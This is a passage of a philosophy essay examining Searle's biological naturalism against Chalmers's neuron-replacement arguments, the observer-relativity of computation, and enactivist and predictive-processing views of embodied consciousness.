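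Chalmers adds that if the material of the brain could affect our experiences in this way, they might be changing now without our noticing, since the molecular details of our neurons change constantly while the neurons go on doing the same job. We dismiss this possibility because we assume that we would notice, but anyone who accepts dancing qualia has given up that assumption. However, a healthy neuron keeps the biochemistry that neurons share throughout these changes, and Searle could say that experience depends on that biochemistry. He could not say which part of it matters, but he has never claimed to know.

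In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2010) challenges the assumption that a person would notice their experience changing. He argues that if the back of the brain passes exactly the same signals to the front, it is not at all absurd for introspection to miss a real difference in experience. Chalmers claimed only that such a failure is implausible, not that it is contradictory. Schwitzgebel's point makes it less implausible by explaining how someone could fail to notice without being irrational or inattentive. The mechanism that monitors their experiences would be working properly but would have received no sign of a change.

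Our evidence that people notice large changes in their experience also comes entirely from ordinary brains. When an apple starts to look different to one of us, the signals in the brain change too. We have never observed a case in which only the material changed and the signals stayed the same, so we should be cautious about assuming that people would notice a change in their experience in such a case. A theory on which we notice our experiences only when they occur in the right material is more complicated than one without that restriction, so Chalmers's arguments still support his principle, but less strongly than he suggests.

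### Searle's three silicon brains

Searle had discussed the gradual replacement of a brain in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, three years before Chalmers's article. Dennett (1993) considered the passage so central that he quoted it at length in his review of the book. Searle asks you to imagine that you are going blind because your brain is deteriorating. Doctors plug silicon chips into your visual cortex, and your sight returns. Your brain continues to deteriorate and the doctors add more chips, until only silicon is left. Searle describes three ways this might turn out.

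In one version of Searle's neuron-replacement thought experiment, your mental life continues exactly as before. Dennett reports that Searle finds this "empirically absurd", though logically possible, which is a much harsher verdict than Searle had given Pylyshyn. In another version, your consciousness slowly shrinks to nothing while your behaviour stays normal. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see, you want to cry out that you have gone blind, but you hear your own voice say that you see a red object. The people around you think that you are doing well. In the third version, your mental life is unaffected but you gradually lose control of your body. You end up conscious but completely paralysed, listening in horror as the doctors give you up for dead.

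Searle uses these cases to show that brain processes, conscious states and outward behaviour are different things, and that one could change without the others. The paralysed patient illustrates this well but is not a counterexample to organisational invariance because, as Chalmers points out, chips that leave a patient paralysed have not preserved the original system's organisation.

The case in which experience shrinks is the important one, because the chips appear to preserve the organisation but lose the mind. It also seems to avoid the difficulty about Joe, since the patient knows he is going blind but cannot say so. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce this knowledge. The patient's beliefs have somehow changed from "Nice basketball game" to "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!", yet his remaining neurons are firing just as they would if he could see,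 and Searle is surely not suggesting that the chips are responsible for the new thoughts.

This reply succeeds. People who lose their sight normally realise it because the loss affects other parts of the brain. In Searle's story, the loss affects nothing outside the replaced area, yet the patient still forms a true belief about it and is horrified. That would be an extraordinary coincidence. Searle cannot easily accept it, because he holds that the behaviour of neurons causes our mental states, and the patient's remaining neurons are behaving as they always did.

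Searle would do better to say that the patient's judgements fade along with the experiences. In his 1997 review of Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind*, he says that only systems capable of consciousness can have any psychology at all, so the robot at the end of Chalmers's series has no beliefs and cannot be mistaken. Joe, halfway along the series, may have only part of a mind. When he exclaims at the bright uniforms, his words may not express a judgement, just as the words in Pylyshyn's example had stopped meaning anything. Joe would then be neither mistaken about his experiences nor trapped inside a body he cannot control.

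Chalmers's argument does not rule this out. He says that Joe makes false judgements "on a functional construal of judgment", but Searle would reject that construal. Chalmers also argues that a change of material could not add *new* judgements, but on this account Joe only loses old ones. The account is peculiar, because Joe still sees something faintly pink and cannot form any opinion about it, however closely he looks. But a philosopher who already thinks that judgement depends on consciousness has no strong reason to consider this impossible.

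### Dennett's objections

Dennett makes a different objection to the shrinking case, that another consciousness may have taken over the body while the patient was dying. The patient faintly hears a voice that is not his own, which may belong to a newcomer who goes by his name, remembers his past and uses his skills. Searle says that the chips failed to duplicate the brain's power to produce conscious states and left out the patient's mental life. But he cannot rule out a newcomer, because he has already granted that a conscious silicon brain is logically possible. Dennett thinks that Searle misses this possibility because he asks us to imagine everything from the patient's point of view.

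Dennett is right that the story does not show that the chips produce no consciousness. Searle could stipulate that they don't, since it is his thought experiment, but he would then have described only a logical possibility, and we still wouldn't know whether real chips would produce consciousness. Dennett also objects that Searle leaves us no way to find out, because neither the doctors nor the patient could tell whether the newcomer existed.

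Dennett's other objection uses Searle's view that consciousness gives an evolutionary advantage by making behaviour more flexible and creative. With the silicon brain, the patient's body still behaves as flexibly as ever. Dennett argues that the patient should therefore conclude that a silicon consciousness is probably providing these benefits.

Dennett calls this a flat contradiction in Searle's book. That is an exaggeration, because consciousness could make animals flexible even if a machine could be flexible without it. The patient's behaviour stays flexible simply because the chips copy his neurons' responses. But this creates a problem for Searle. If copying those responses is enough to produce flexible behaviour, they were already enough in the original brain, and it is hard to see what consciousness contributed. This is Kim's question about the pain and the raised arm in another form.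 If Searle says instead that behaviour would become clumsy without consciousness, then the case in which experience shrinks and behaviour stays normal could not happen.

### What does it mean to notice?

Searle and Chalmers debated fading and dancing qualia in 1997. In his review, Searle says that Chalmers's argument merely repeats the point at issue. He asks us to imagine a robot that behaves as if it were conscious but has nothing like the brain structure needed to cause consciousness. The robot would have the functional organisation without consciousness, and Searle thinks nothing in Chalmers's argument shows this to be impossible.

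Searle's counterexample assumes the point in dispute, that a robot with our functional organisation would lack consciousness. Chalmers agrees that we can imagine such a robot, but argues that believing in it commits us to believing in people like Joe. The review does not discuss Joe's mistakes.

Chalmers summarised his argument in a letter to The New York Review of Books, writing that if his principle were false, someone's experience could change massively without the person ever being able to notice. Searle replied that "notice" was ambiguous. Chalmers allows many psychological words to have one sense that requires consciousness and another that does not, and Searle took "notice" here to refer only to the behaviour of noticing. On that reading, the argument assumes that a change in what a person consciously notices must come with a change in functional organisation, which is what Chalmers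 set out to prove.

Searle is right that the word "notice" needs care. If it describes only what people say and do, then a person whose organisation stays the same notices nothing, but that isn't absurd, because he might be fully aware of the change and unable to show it. The argument works only if his conscious noticing has to stay the same too. Chalmers does not just assume that it must. In the reply on his website, he points to his case against the shrinking patient, where he argues that such hidden awareness would require a bizarre and arbitrary law to connect brain states with beliefs. Searle never answered that argument in the exchange.

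So the charge of begging the question fails against the claim that the subject would secretly notice, but it has more force against the claim that a subject who failed to notice would be absurdly mistaken. Someone who thinks experience depends on biochemistry should expect a change of material to affect experience without affecting the mechanisms that report it. Chalmers can call this implausible, but much of the implausibility comes from a connection between experience and functioning that his opponent has already rejected.

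### The paralysed patients

Searle also offered a real counterexample, Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord that causes total paralysis in severe cases. In his review, he says that some of these patients have a normal conscious life while their doctors believe they are unconscious or even brain-dead. They resemble the third patient in his story about the silicon brain. He concludes that consciousness can exist without the appropriate functional organisation.

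In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Chalmers objected that this gets the logic of his claim wrong. He claims that beings with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, which does not imply that beings whose organisation differs from ours are unconscious. A conscious patient who functions differently is therefore not a counterexample to his claim.

Searle then changed the example. He asked what the patients were supposed to function differently from, since he said their physical behaviour was exactly like that of totally unconscious people. If the two groups did have the same functional organisation but differed in consciousness, the principle would be false.

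Chalmers replied that conscious but paralysed patients share only their behaviour with unconscious people. Much happens in their brains that does not happen in an unconscious person's, and a functional organisation includes those internal causes and effects. Philosophers moved from behaviourism to functionalism partly to account for paralysed people and for perfect actors, who can behave as if they were in pain when they are not.

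Searle defines functional organisation in the same way in his review, so he should agree that two motionless people can have entirely different organisations. The Guillain-Barré patients refute a crude behaviourism that neither Searle nor Chalmers held. They also fit Chalmers's principle rather well, since the disease leaves the brain's organisation largely intact and the patients remain conscious.

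### A law of nature, not an identity

Chalmers concludes only that, given the actual laws of nature, the right functional organisation is always accompanied by the corresponding experiences. Even if his argument succeeds, it does not establish the ordinary functionalist view that pain is a functional state. He sees two reasons why the argument cannot go further. Fading and dancing qualia are implausible but intelligible, so they remain logically possible. The argument also starts from the observed fact that some brains are conscious. Without that fact, it could show at most that if one system with a certain organisation has an experience, every system with that organisation has it.

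Most property dualists think that two people with identical brains would have identical experiences, but they do not conclude that an experience is a brain state. Chalmers compares his own view with theirs, because he thinks that a law connects organisation with experience but that the two are different things. So Searle's complaint that functionalists identify pains with physical states does not apply to Chalmers, even if it applies to others.

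The principle also leaves open what a conscious system could be made of. Andreas Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that it would be true even if only neurons, glia (the brain's other main type of cell) and similar cells could have the organisation that consciousness requires. Chalmers makes a similar point about the objection that no chip could do a neuron's job. If that were so, there would be no silicon isomorphs, and the principle would imply nothing about silicon. He expects artificial neurons to be possible in principle, but his argument does not prove that they are.

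The principle also leaves open which other kinds of organisation produce consciousness. It doesn't cover a computer that answers questions as well as a person but works differently inside. It therefore gives strong AI less support than it may appear to, because Chalmers's argument applies to a machine only if its program reproduces the organisation of a brain, not just a person's conversation.

Searle could accept much of this without giving up biological naturalism, which already allows for conscious machines made of other materials. In the 1997 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he adds that scientists might discover general principles that let them "abstract away from the biology". Organisational invariance could be one of those principles. Neurons would still cause consciousness, as Searle says, but they would do so because of how they act on one another. Chips that acted on one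 another in the same way would then have the causal powers he demands. But he would have to give up his certainty that no arrangement of water pipes or beer cans could have a mind.

Searle also says that a perfect match between organisation and consciousness would not tell us how the organisation causes a feeling. He is right, and Chalmers agrees that his own principle is not a fundamental theory of consciousness. But a law can be true before anyone can explain it, and Searle relies on this when he says that brains cause consciousness in a way nobody yet understands. Searle's more radical objection is that functional organisation cannot cause anything, because it exists only relative to an observer.

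## Is a system's organisation a fact about it or an observer's description?

Searle calls a feature *observer-relative* if it exists only because somebody interprets or uses a thing in a certain way. A banknote's value is observer-relative because it depends on people treating the note as money, whereas its weight doesn't depend on anyone. If functional organisation is also observer-relative, it cannot produce consciousness. Observers are already conscious, so a feature that depends on them cannot explain how consciousness arises.

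Searle first made this objection about computation, in his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, which is the basis of chapter 9 of *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He says there that he should have seen the point ten years earlier. In the Chinese room argument, he had assumed that computers really manipulate symbols and denied only that this was enough for meaning. Now he argued that nothing manipulates symbols in its own right except a person who consciously follows rules.

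### The wall and the symbols

Searle starts from Alan Turing's definition of computation. In the 1930s Turing described a machine that rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape according to a list of instructions. A home computer contains no tape and no 0s or 1s, only physical states that engineers have decided to count as 0s and 1s. Searle reports that Ned Block said levels of 4 and 7 volts could play this role, and so could an arrangement of cats, mice and cheese in which a cat strains at its leash and pulls open a gate. Zenon Pylyshyn suggested pigeons trained to peck.

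Functionalists see nothing odd in this, since a carburettor can be brass or steel. Searle rejects the comparison. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which limits what it can be made from, but almost anything can stand for a 0.

Searle draws two conclusions, which readers easily confuse. In his wall argument, he concludes that computation is everywhere. He says the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's formal structure. If the wall is big enough, it is running every program, including any program that runs in the brain. In his syntax argument, he concludes that being a symbol is not a physical property. Physicists can discover an object's mass, but they could not discover by examining a circuit that a certain voltage is a 1, because it is a 1 only if someone has assigned it that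 role.

Searle's syntax argument does not depend on the wall example, because even if only one object in the universe matched the structure of WordStar, somebody would still have to interpret its states as symbols. He thought this the deeper argument, and he accepted that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. He concluded that the claim that the brain is a digital computer is not even false, because it has no clear sense, like the question of whether the brain is a book. In The New York Review of Books, he allowed that somebody might yet give the claim a clear sense.

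### A clock that passes for a lamp switch

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a more detailed version of the wall argument in 1988. Chalmers (1996) sets it out and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite-state automaton is a list of states with rules that say which state follows which. The automaton in Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. He takes any ordinary object, such as a rock, and divides its history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages. Outside radiation constantly affects the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. We can therefore stipulate that its states in the odd-numbered stages count as A and those in the even-numbered stages count as B. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton should.

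Chalmers objects that the rock does this only by luck. If the weather had been slightly different, the rock might have gone into a state to which Putnam had assigned no letter. But a clock goes through its states reliably, so with a few additions it will implement any automaton that takes no inputs. Chalmers accepts this and infers that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

The trick fails once the automaton has inputs. Imagine an automaton that works like the push switch on a lamp. State A is off and state B is on. Pressing the button changes the state, which otherwise stays the same. Now suppose someone glues a button to the case of a clock, connects it to nothing, and presses it during the first, third and fourth minutes after noon.

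| Clock reading | Button during the previous minute | State the lamp switch would be in |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | (start) | A (off) |
| 12:01 | pressed | B (on) |
| 12:02 | not pressed | B (on) |
| 12:03 | pressed | A (off) |
| 12:04 | pressed | B (on) |

If we count the readings 12:00 and 12:03 as A and the other three as B, the clock matches the lamp switch perfectly. But if nobody had pressed the button during the first minute, the lamp switch would have stayed in A, while the clock would still have shown 12:01, which our mapping counts as B. If we counted 12:01 as A instead, the mapping would fail for the case in which somebody did press the button, so no mapping works for both cases. The clock matches one possible history of the lamp switch but lacks the structure that would have produced the others.

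Chalmers holds that implementation requires that structure. A system implements an automaton only if it *would* go into the right next state for every combination of state and input, including inputs it never receives. He says a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does, but it could not have responded differently if the world had been different.

### Combinatorial-state automata

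Adding inputs still lets too many objects count as implementations, as Chalmers himself shows. Suppose an object keeps a record of every input and also has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Different histories leave the object in different states, and we can assign each state whatever letter we need. Chalmers imagines a simple machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and a complicated one that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. With a record and a dial attached, the simple machine counts as an implementation of the complicated one. Chalmers finds this hard to accept, and he blames the formalism for treating the whole state of a machine as a single item with no parts.

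He therefore proposes the *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose state is a list of values, one for each component, such as [on, off, on]. As in his definition of functional organisation, rules specify how each component's next value depends on the others and on the input. A physical system implements the automaton only if it has a separate region for each component and these regions affect one another according to the rules. This must hold for every possible combination of values, including those that never occur.

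Three on-off components have only eight combinations, but the number grows quickly. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) considers an automaton with 1,000 components that can each take ten values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and each must lead reliably to the right one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible successors. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would meet all these conditions is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ multiplied by itself 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times. Chalmers admits that nobody can prove that Searle's wall doesn't meet them, since we don't know everything about matter, but anyone who thinks it does would need a remarkably strong argument.

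The definition still includes some cases that it should exclude. If every component stored the previous values of all the components at every step, we could again choose a mapping that made the system meet the definition. Such a system with three components would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No such system is likely to exist, but Chalmers agrees that it would not really be implementing the automaton, and he leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

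Another question is why things that never happen should matter to what somebody feels. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers by returning to Putnam's construction, and Chalmers mentions a related argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Suppose one part of a system is idle during an experience, and somebody blocks a connection that would have mattered only if things had gone differently. The system no longer implements the same automaton, but nothing that actually happens in it has changed, so it is hard to believe that the experience would change or disappear.

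This is a serious difficulty for computational functionalism, and Chalmers says only that it needs a full treatment of its own. If only actual events matter to experience, a functionalist cannot dismiss the clock by pointing to what it would have done in other circumstances. But the difficulty concerns whether organisation is enough for consciousness. It gives no reason to think that organisation depends on an observer, because whether a connection is blocked is a physical fact.

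### What the labels add

Searle anticipated a reply like Chalmers's. In his 1990 address he mentions unpublished work by Brian Smith, Vinod Goel and John Batali, who wanted the definition of computation to include features such as causal relations among program states. He thought such restrictions were reasonable but "no help", because syntax would still be observer-relative. So Chalmers's theory of implementation defeats the wall argument, which Searle was prepared to give up, but does not yet answer the syntax argument.

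Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, tries to say what is right in the syntax argument. He thinks the term "observer-relative" is misleading, since nobody makes a machine compute by watching it or believing that it computes. Whether a machine is a digital computer depends instead on a past decision by its designers, who assigned 0 to one kind of electronic state and 1 to another, and could just as well have done the reverse. Once they have made that assignment, it is an objective matter whether the machine is a computer, just as it is an objective matter whether a piece of paper is currency once a central bank has issued it.

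Preston still thinks Searle is right about something important. Physicists, chemists and biologists never suppose that what a system does depends on someone having labelled its parts. So computers literally compute, but this is not the kind of fact a natural science discovers. If scientists decide to say that cells or brains compute too, they will be extending the concept of computation, which may be sensible.

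Suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high when both its inputs are high, and low otherwise. If engineers let a high voltage stand for 1, the gate computes "and", because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If they let a high voltage stand for 0, it computes "or", because it outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1. As Preston says, which logical function the gate computes depends on an assignment. But the output voltage is high only when both inputs are high under either assignment, so this fact about the gate's causal organisation doesn't depend on how the voltages are labelled.

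Causal organisation is different from syntax. Chalmers defines a computation, for the purposes of implementation, as "an abstract specification of causal organization". In his theory the 0s and 1s are only a notation for how some parts of a system affect others. If he is right that experience depends on organisation, it depends on those effects and not on the notation. Searle's argument therefore works against the claim that the brain contains symbols that nobody put there, but not against Chalmers's claim about experience.

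Searle also considers the response that the 0s and 1s are just shorthand, and that we are really interested in a system with discrete physical states and transitions between them. He answers that a physical state is a *computational* state only relative to an assignment. Even if that is so, it doesn't make the transitions themselves depend on anyone. He even grants that scientists could discover a pattern of events in his brain that matched the running of vi, a text editor on his computer. He compares this with finding natural objects shaped like chairs. We could discover their shape, but not that they were functioning as chairs, because that would require someone to use them or regard them as chairs. Chalmers needs only the pattern, which corresponds to the shape in this comparison.

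The same distinction helps with what Searle calls the homunculus fallacy, the mistake of explaining the mind as if a little person in the brain were reading its symbols. Dennett answered that we can replace a clever homunculus with a team of stupider ones. A computer multiplies six by eight by repeatedly adding six, and it adds by simple operations on binary digits. The parts at the bottom only switch between 0 and 1, which requires no intelligence. Searle replies that somebody still has to interpret the bottom-level states as 0 and 1. He is right if the theory needs those states to be symbols, but a part can switch between two voltages without an interpreter.

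### Does the pattern do any work?

Searle also replies that even a pattern which really exists in the brain would explain nothing. He was typing his lecture on a machine that simulated an old-fashioned typewriter, and he points out that nobody concludes from this that typewriters work by running word-processing programs. We could also describe a nail as using the impact of the hammer and the density of the wood to compute how far to travel, but this would not help us understand hammering.

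The typewriter is a good example against anyone who infers that the brain must be running a program just because that program produces the same results. It is less effective against Chalmers, because a typewriter and a word processor do not share the kind of detailed organisation he has in mind. Both turn keystrokes into letters, but their internal parts do not affect one another in corresponding ways.

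Searle also makes a general argument that patterns explain nothing. A running program, he says, has "no causal powers other than those of the implementing medium", because it has no real existence beyond that medium and its 0s and 1s exist only for an observer. But the causal organisation, unlike these labels, exists without an observer. Nor does a lack of additional powers show, by Searle's own standard, that organisation explains nothing. He believes that a piston's solidity has no causal powers beyond those of its molecules, and that consciousness has none beyond those of the neurons, yet he insists that both are real and can explain things.

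### Hearts and thermostats

In his 1997 exchange with Chalmers in The New York Review of Books, Searle extended the charge of observer-relativity from computation to functional organisation and information. He said that tree rings carry information about a tree's age only for someone who can interpret them, and that a device is a thermostat only to someone who can interpret it or use it as one. Without observers, he argued, these notions become empty, because everything has some functional organisation. In 1990 he had said almost the opposite about thermostats, grouping them with carburettors as things we define by their physical effects and contrasting them with computers.

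The complaint about emptiness is easy to answer. Chalmers pointed out on his website that everything has mass, too, and nobody thinks this makes the notion of mass empty. We explain the sun's strong gravity by its particular, very large mass. In the same way, a theory of consciousness would appeal to a brain's particular organisation, which few other things share.

The charge of observer-relativity is harder to assess because it is connected with Searle's general view of biological function. Dennett quotes a passage from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* in which Searle says that a heart has causes and effects but no functions beyond these. On this view, people who call pumping the heart's function are singling out the effect that matters to them. Dennett thinks this has the absurd consequence that if one biologist says an eagle's wings are for flying and another says they are racks for displaying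 decorative feathers, neither is closer to the truth. Preston also objects that his heart pumps his blood regardless of how anyone treats it.

Searle can answer both objections. He agrees that hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks, and in 1990 he used this example to explain what he meant by an intrinsic fact. He considers observer-relative only the further claim that pumping is what the heart is *for*, so that a heart which stops has failed to do what it should. He can also say which of Dennett's biologists knows more about eagles. Wings lift the bird into the air, and this helped its ancestors to survive. Both are causal facts, and Searle denies only that they amount to a purpose.

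But the same answer undermines what he told Chalmers. The "function" in "functional organisation" is a causal role, not a purpose. If hearts would still pump blood in a world without observers, a certain neuron would still fire there whenever two others did. Trees would still add a ring each year, even with nobody to work out their age. Searle's remarks about thermostats in 1990 and 1997 are consistent if he meant that a device's effects are intrinsic and only its purpose, controlling temperature, is observer-relative. But Chalmers's theory does not mention purposes.

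Searle also depends on facts about organisation. Chalmers, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, reports him as saying that thermostats are not conscious because they lack the right "structure". Searle could not rule them out on that ground if structure were only an observer's way of describing them. In his reply, he asks why engineers could not build an artificial brain that causes consciousness if they can build an artificial heart that pumps blood. The artificial heart is a good replacement because of its effect on the blood, and Searle says that causal facts of this kind are independent of observers.

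### What an emergent1 feature needs

The causal interactions that explain an emergent1 feature make up the system's causal organisation, and they occur whether or not anyone describes them. Searle's theory therefore requires consciousness to depend on causal organisation at some level of detail. So he needs a reason other than observer-relativity to reject his opponents' comparison of consciousness with something like timekeeping.

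A combinatorial-state automaton does not necessarily capture everything that consciousness needs. It specifies which states lead to which others, but not the forces and materials that produce these transitions. It therefore cannot capture some emergent features, such as the liquidity of water. Chalmers agrees with Searle that it cannot capture digestion either. A stomach implements some computation, as every physical system does, but a computer that implemented the same one would not digest anything. Chalmers thinks that minds are different because they depend on organisation alone.

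Searle's opponents should concentrate their attack on this question. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, holds that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. His position doesn't require him to claim that causal structure depends on the observer. Chalmers himself calls it plausible but not obvious that minds arise from causal organisation. He is equally cautious about whether an automaton with discrete states could capture that organisation, which might be continuous or even impossible to compute.

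Observers still have a small role in Chalmers's theory. The computer on his desk was running a text editor and a clock program at the same time, and people could choose which to describe. In this sense, he says, implementation is "interest-relative". But nobody can choose in this way whether a person is in pain. Chalmers replies that one object may implement several organisations that each produce a mind, and would then have several minds, whatever anyone chose to describe. This keeps consciousness independent of observers, but he still has to say which organisations produce a mind, just as Searle has to say which interactions do.

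## Is the brain too small a system to explain consciousness?

Searle expected neurobiologists to discover which interactions within the brain produce consciousness. Some critics agree with him that minds are biological but think the brain is too small a system to explain them. A brain is one organ of an animal that has to feed itself, avoid danger and deal with other animals, so these critics want to explain the mind in terms of the whole animal, or the animal together with its surroundings.

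### Organisms that make themselves

Much of this criticism starts from autopoiesis, or "self-production", which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela considered distinctive of living things. A cell takes in nutrients and turns them into the molecules it consists of. Some of these molecules form a membrane, which holds the rest close enough together to keep reacting, and these reactions keep repairing the membrane. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth contrasts this with a car factory, which produces cars but not itself.

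Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch proposed what Thompson calls the enactive approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Thompson later extended and revised it, according to the review *Mind in Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. *Making sense of sense making* (2012) defines cognition, on this approach, as the "sense-making" of agents that produce and sustain themselves and so bring about their own domains of meaning and value. For example, sugar is just a molecule to a chemist, but it is food to a bacterium swimming towards it, because the bacterium needs it to go on existing. *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience* (Thompson 2012) relates mental life to three levels of bodily activity: the body's regulation of itself, the loop between sensing and moving, and interaction with other subjects.

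Thompson (2007) argues in *Mind in life* that where there is life there is mind, and that the self-organising features of mind are an enriched version of those of life. This gives him an answer to Searle that other critics lack. Searle says that a heart has a purpose only for an observer. But an animal whose heart stops will soon cease to exist, so its self-maintenance seems to set a standard that the heart can fail to meet, whether or not anyone is watching. Searle could reply that this is one more causal fact, and that dying is bad for an animal only if something matters to it, which requires a mind. Thompson thinks that things start to matter with the simplest organisms. Even if he is right, sugar could matter to a bacterium in this sense without the bacterium feeling anything. The continuity of life and mind therefore helps explain where meaning comes from more than why anything is conscious.

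Other biological critics object to Searle's focus on the individual. They say that living things and their surroundings define one another. For example, the colours of flowers and the eyes of bees evolved together, so a biologist who studied only one could not fully explain it. These critics regard social and cultural processes as inseparable parts of the mind. They also want Searle to give up his objectivism, roughly the assumption that what the world is like does not depend on the organisms that live in it.

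The point about culture has some force for intentionality. People learn most of their concepts from others, and nobody could think about money if no society had ever used it. But someone stranded alone on an island can still think in the language other people taught him, so the people who caused him to have these thoughts don't need to be there for him to have them. The case against objectivism is weaker. If bees and flowers shaped one another, that is true whatever anyone thinks, so the example is itself the kind of objective fact Searle believes in.

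Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that "enactivism" covers a family of objections. The one that most directly threatens Searle's account of consciousness is that experience depends on a living body, not just a brain.

### The brain in a vat

Searle held that brain processes are enough for experience. When a hammer hits someone's thumb, receptors and nerves in the arm help to cause the pain, but the pain is a state of the brain, and it would hurt just as much if something else had set off the same neurons. He once remarked that each of us is already a brain in a vat, with the skull as the vat and nerve impulses as the incoming messages. In the usual version of this thought experiment, scientists keep a brain alive in a tank and feed it the signals a body would send. If the brain's activity is the same as before, Searle would say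 that the experiences are the same too, even though most of the person's beliefs about their surroundings are now false.

Searle shared the prevailing view. As Maiese (2011) describes it in *The essential embodiment thesis*, neural activity depends on the body only "instrumentally", and mental life in no way consists in what the body does. Familiar evidence supports this view. Amputees feel pain in limbs they no longer have, and surgeons can produce sensations by stimulating the cortex of an awake patient. But these patients still have most of their bodies, so such cases show only that an experience can occur without a particular part of the body.

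Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, object that nobody has thought carefully enough about the vat. It would have to bring oxygen and glucose to the neurons that needed them, carry away the waste, and adjust the brain's hormone supply in response to what the brain had just done. Because an animal's movements change what it senses, every signal leaving the brain along a motor nerve would also have to affect the signals coming in. Thompson and Cosmelli argue that a vat that did all this would be a substitute body, so the brain would belong to an embodied agent. Cosmelli and Thompson (2012) define a body as a self-regulating system with its own internal processes that can sense the outside world and act on it. They conclude that we should assume by default that experience requires brain and body working together as a single system.

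The argument casts doubt on whether a brain could work normally without something like a body, but it does not show that the body is part of what experience consists of. A fish in a tank may die without a pump, but the pump is not part of the fish. In Searle's own example, thirst begins with a secretion from the kidneys. He can count the kidneys among the causes of thirst and still hold that the thirst itself is in the brain.

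One way to tell a cause of experience from a constituent is to ask whether the experience would change if the body changed but the brain's activity did not. People with artificial hearts are conscious, and nobody thinks that replacing their hearts removed part of their minds. Thompson and Cosmelli could answer that the artificial heart has become part of the patient's body. They could add that the brain's activity would not stay the same for long if the whole body changed, because the brain and body continually affect each other.

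Andy Clark thinks that a notebook can be part of someone's memory, but he is more conservative about consciousness. In a passage that Hanna quotes in *Minding the Body*, Clark argues that neural mechanisms constitute consciousness, while the rest of the body and the outside world only support or trigger it. He reasons that the body outside the nervous system is too slow to take part if conscious experience requires very fast processing and the body acts as a low-pass filter. Such a filter lets slow changes through and smooths out fast ones.

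This is more convincing for hearing a melody than for feeling tired or gloomy, which may follow slow changes in blood chemistry. But it could be that those changes, too, affect experience only by affecting neurons. Constant interaction also doesn't turn two things into one. A horse and its rider respond to each other at every step, but the rider's experiences are not states of the horse.

Searle used patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome unsuccessfully against Chalmers, but they are better evidence here. Total paralysis interrupts the loop between moving and sensing, yet the patients remain conscious, so experience does not require a person to keep acting on their surroundings. But their bodies still regulate their temperature and blood sugar, so the patients do not show that a brain could be conscious without a self-regulating body.

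The brain-in-a-vat thought experiment does not show that brain activity is enough for consciousness either, because anyone who imagines the brain having its usual experiences in the vat has already assumed that it is. Searle's position is the more plausible one, since every known effect of the body on experience seems to pass through the brain, but he has not proved it.

Bringing in the body would not close the gap that Nagel found between neurons and experience either. Thompson (2011) hopes in *Précis of Mind in Life* that his account of the self-organising body will help with it. *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology* contains the blunt reply that attention to bodily processes "makes no progress on the hard problem", which is the problem of why any physical process comes with experience. If no amount of information about neurons shows us why there must be pain, it is hard to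 see how information about the heart and gut would.

### Seth on staying alive

Seth uses the name "biological naturalism" for a different claim, that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Searle required the right causal powers, but he didn't require life. Seth keeps Searle's view that consciousness is a biological phenomenon and that simulating it on a computer need not produce it. He adds a reason why the causal powers might belong to living things.

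Seth begins with *predictive processing*, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its incoming signals and uses the errors to correct its predictions. He holds that what we consciously perceive is the brain's current best guess about the causes of those signals. The brain also makes predictions about the inside of the body, but these serve more to control the body's state than to discover it. For example, a prediction that blood sugar is at a certain level can serve as a target, which the animal reaches by releasing stored sugar or by eating. Seth thinks this difference helps explain why emotions feel good or bad, whereas visual experiences present us with objects in space.

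Seth connects prediction with life through the neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle*. A living thing can survive only in a narrow range of states. The "surprisal" of a signal is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the signal according to a model of the organism and its world. If a body temperature of about 37°C has a probability of 0.9, its surprisal is roughly 0.1, while a temperature with a probability of 0.0001 has a surprisal of 9.2. An organism that keeps its surprisal low on average therefore stays in the states in which it can live. It cannot measure this average directly, but it has access to free energy, a quantity that depends on its sensory signals and is never lower than the surprisal. Under certain mathematical assumptions, an organism reduces its free energy by reducing its prediction errors. Seth suggests that a cell keeping itself alive and a brain perceiving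 the world are, in some physical sense, doing the same thing, though he acknowledges that scientists still argue about what this means.

Each neuron also needs to stay alive. Seth cites work by Chintaluri and Vogels indicating that some neurons fire to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds as well as to send signals. He takes another example from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Nitric oxide carries signals in the brain by diffusing freely through cell membranes, so chips that replaced neurons would have to detect it in an impossibly large number of places. Searle could have used these examples when Pylyshyn asked him what a chip would lack. They make it doubtful that any real chip could do everything a neuron does, but they don't show that a chip that did so would still lack something.

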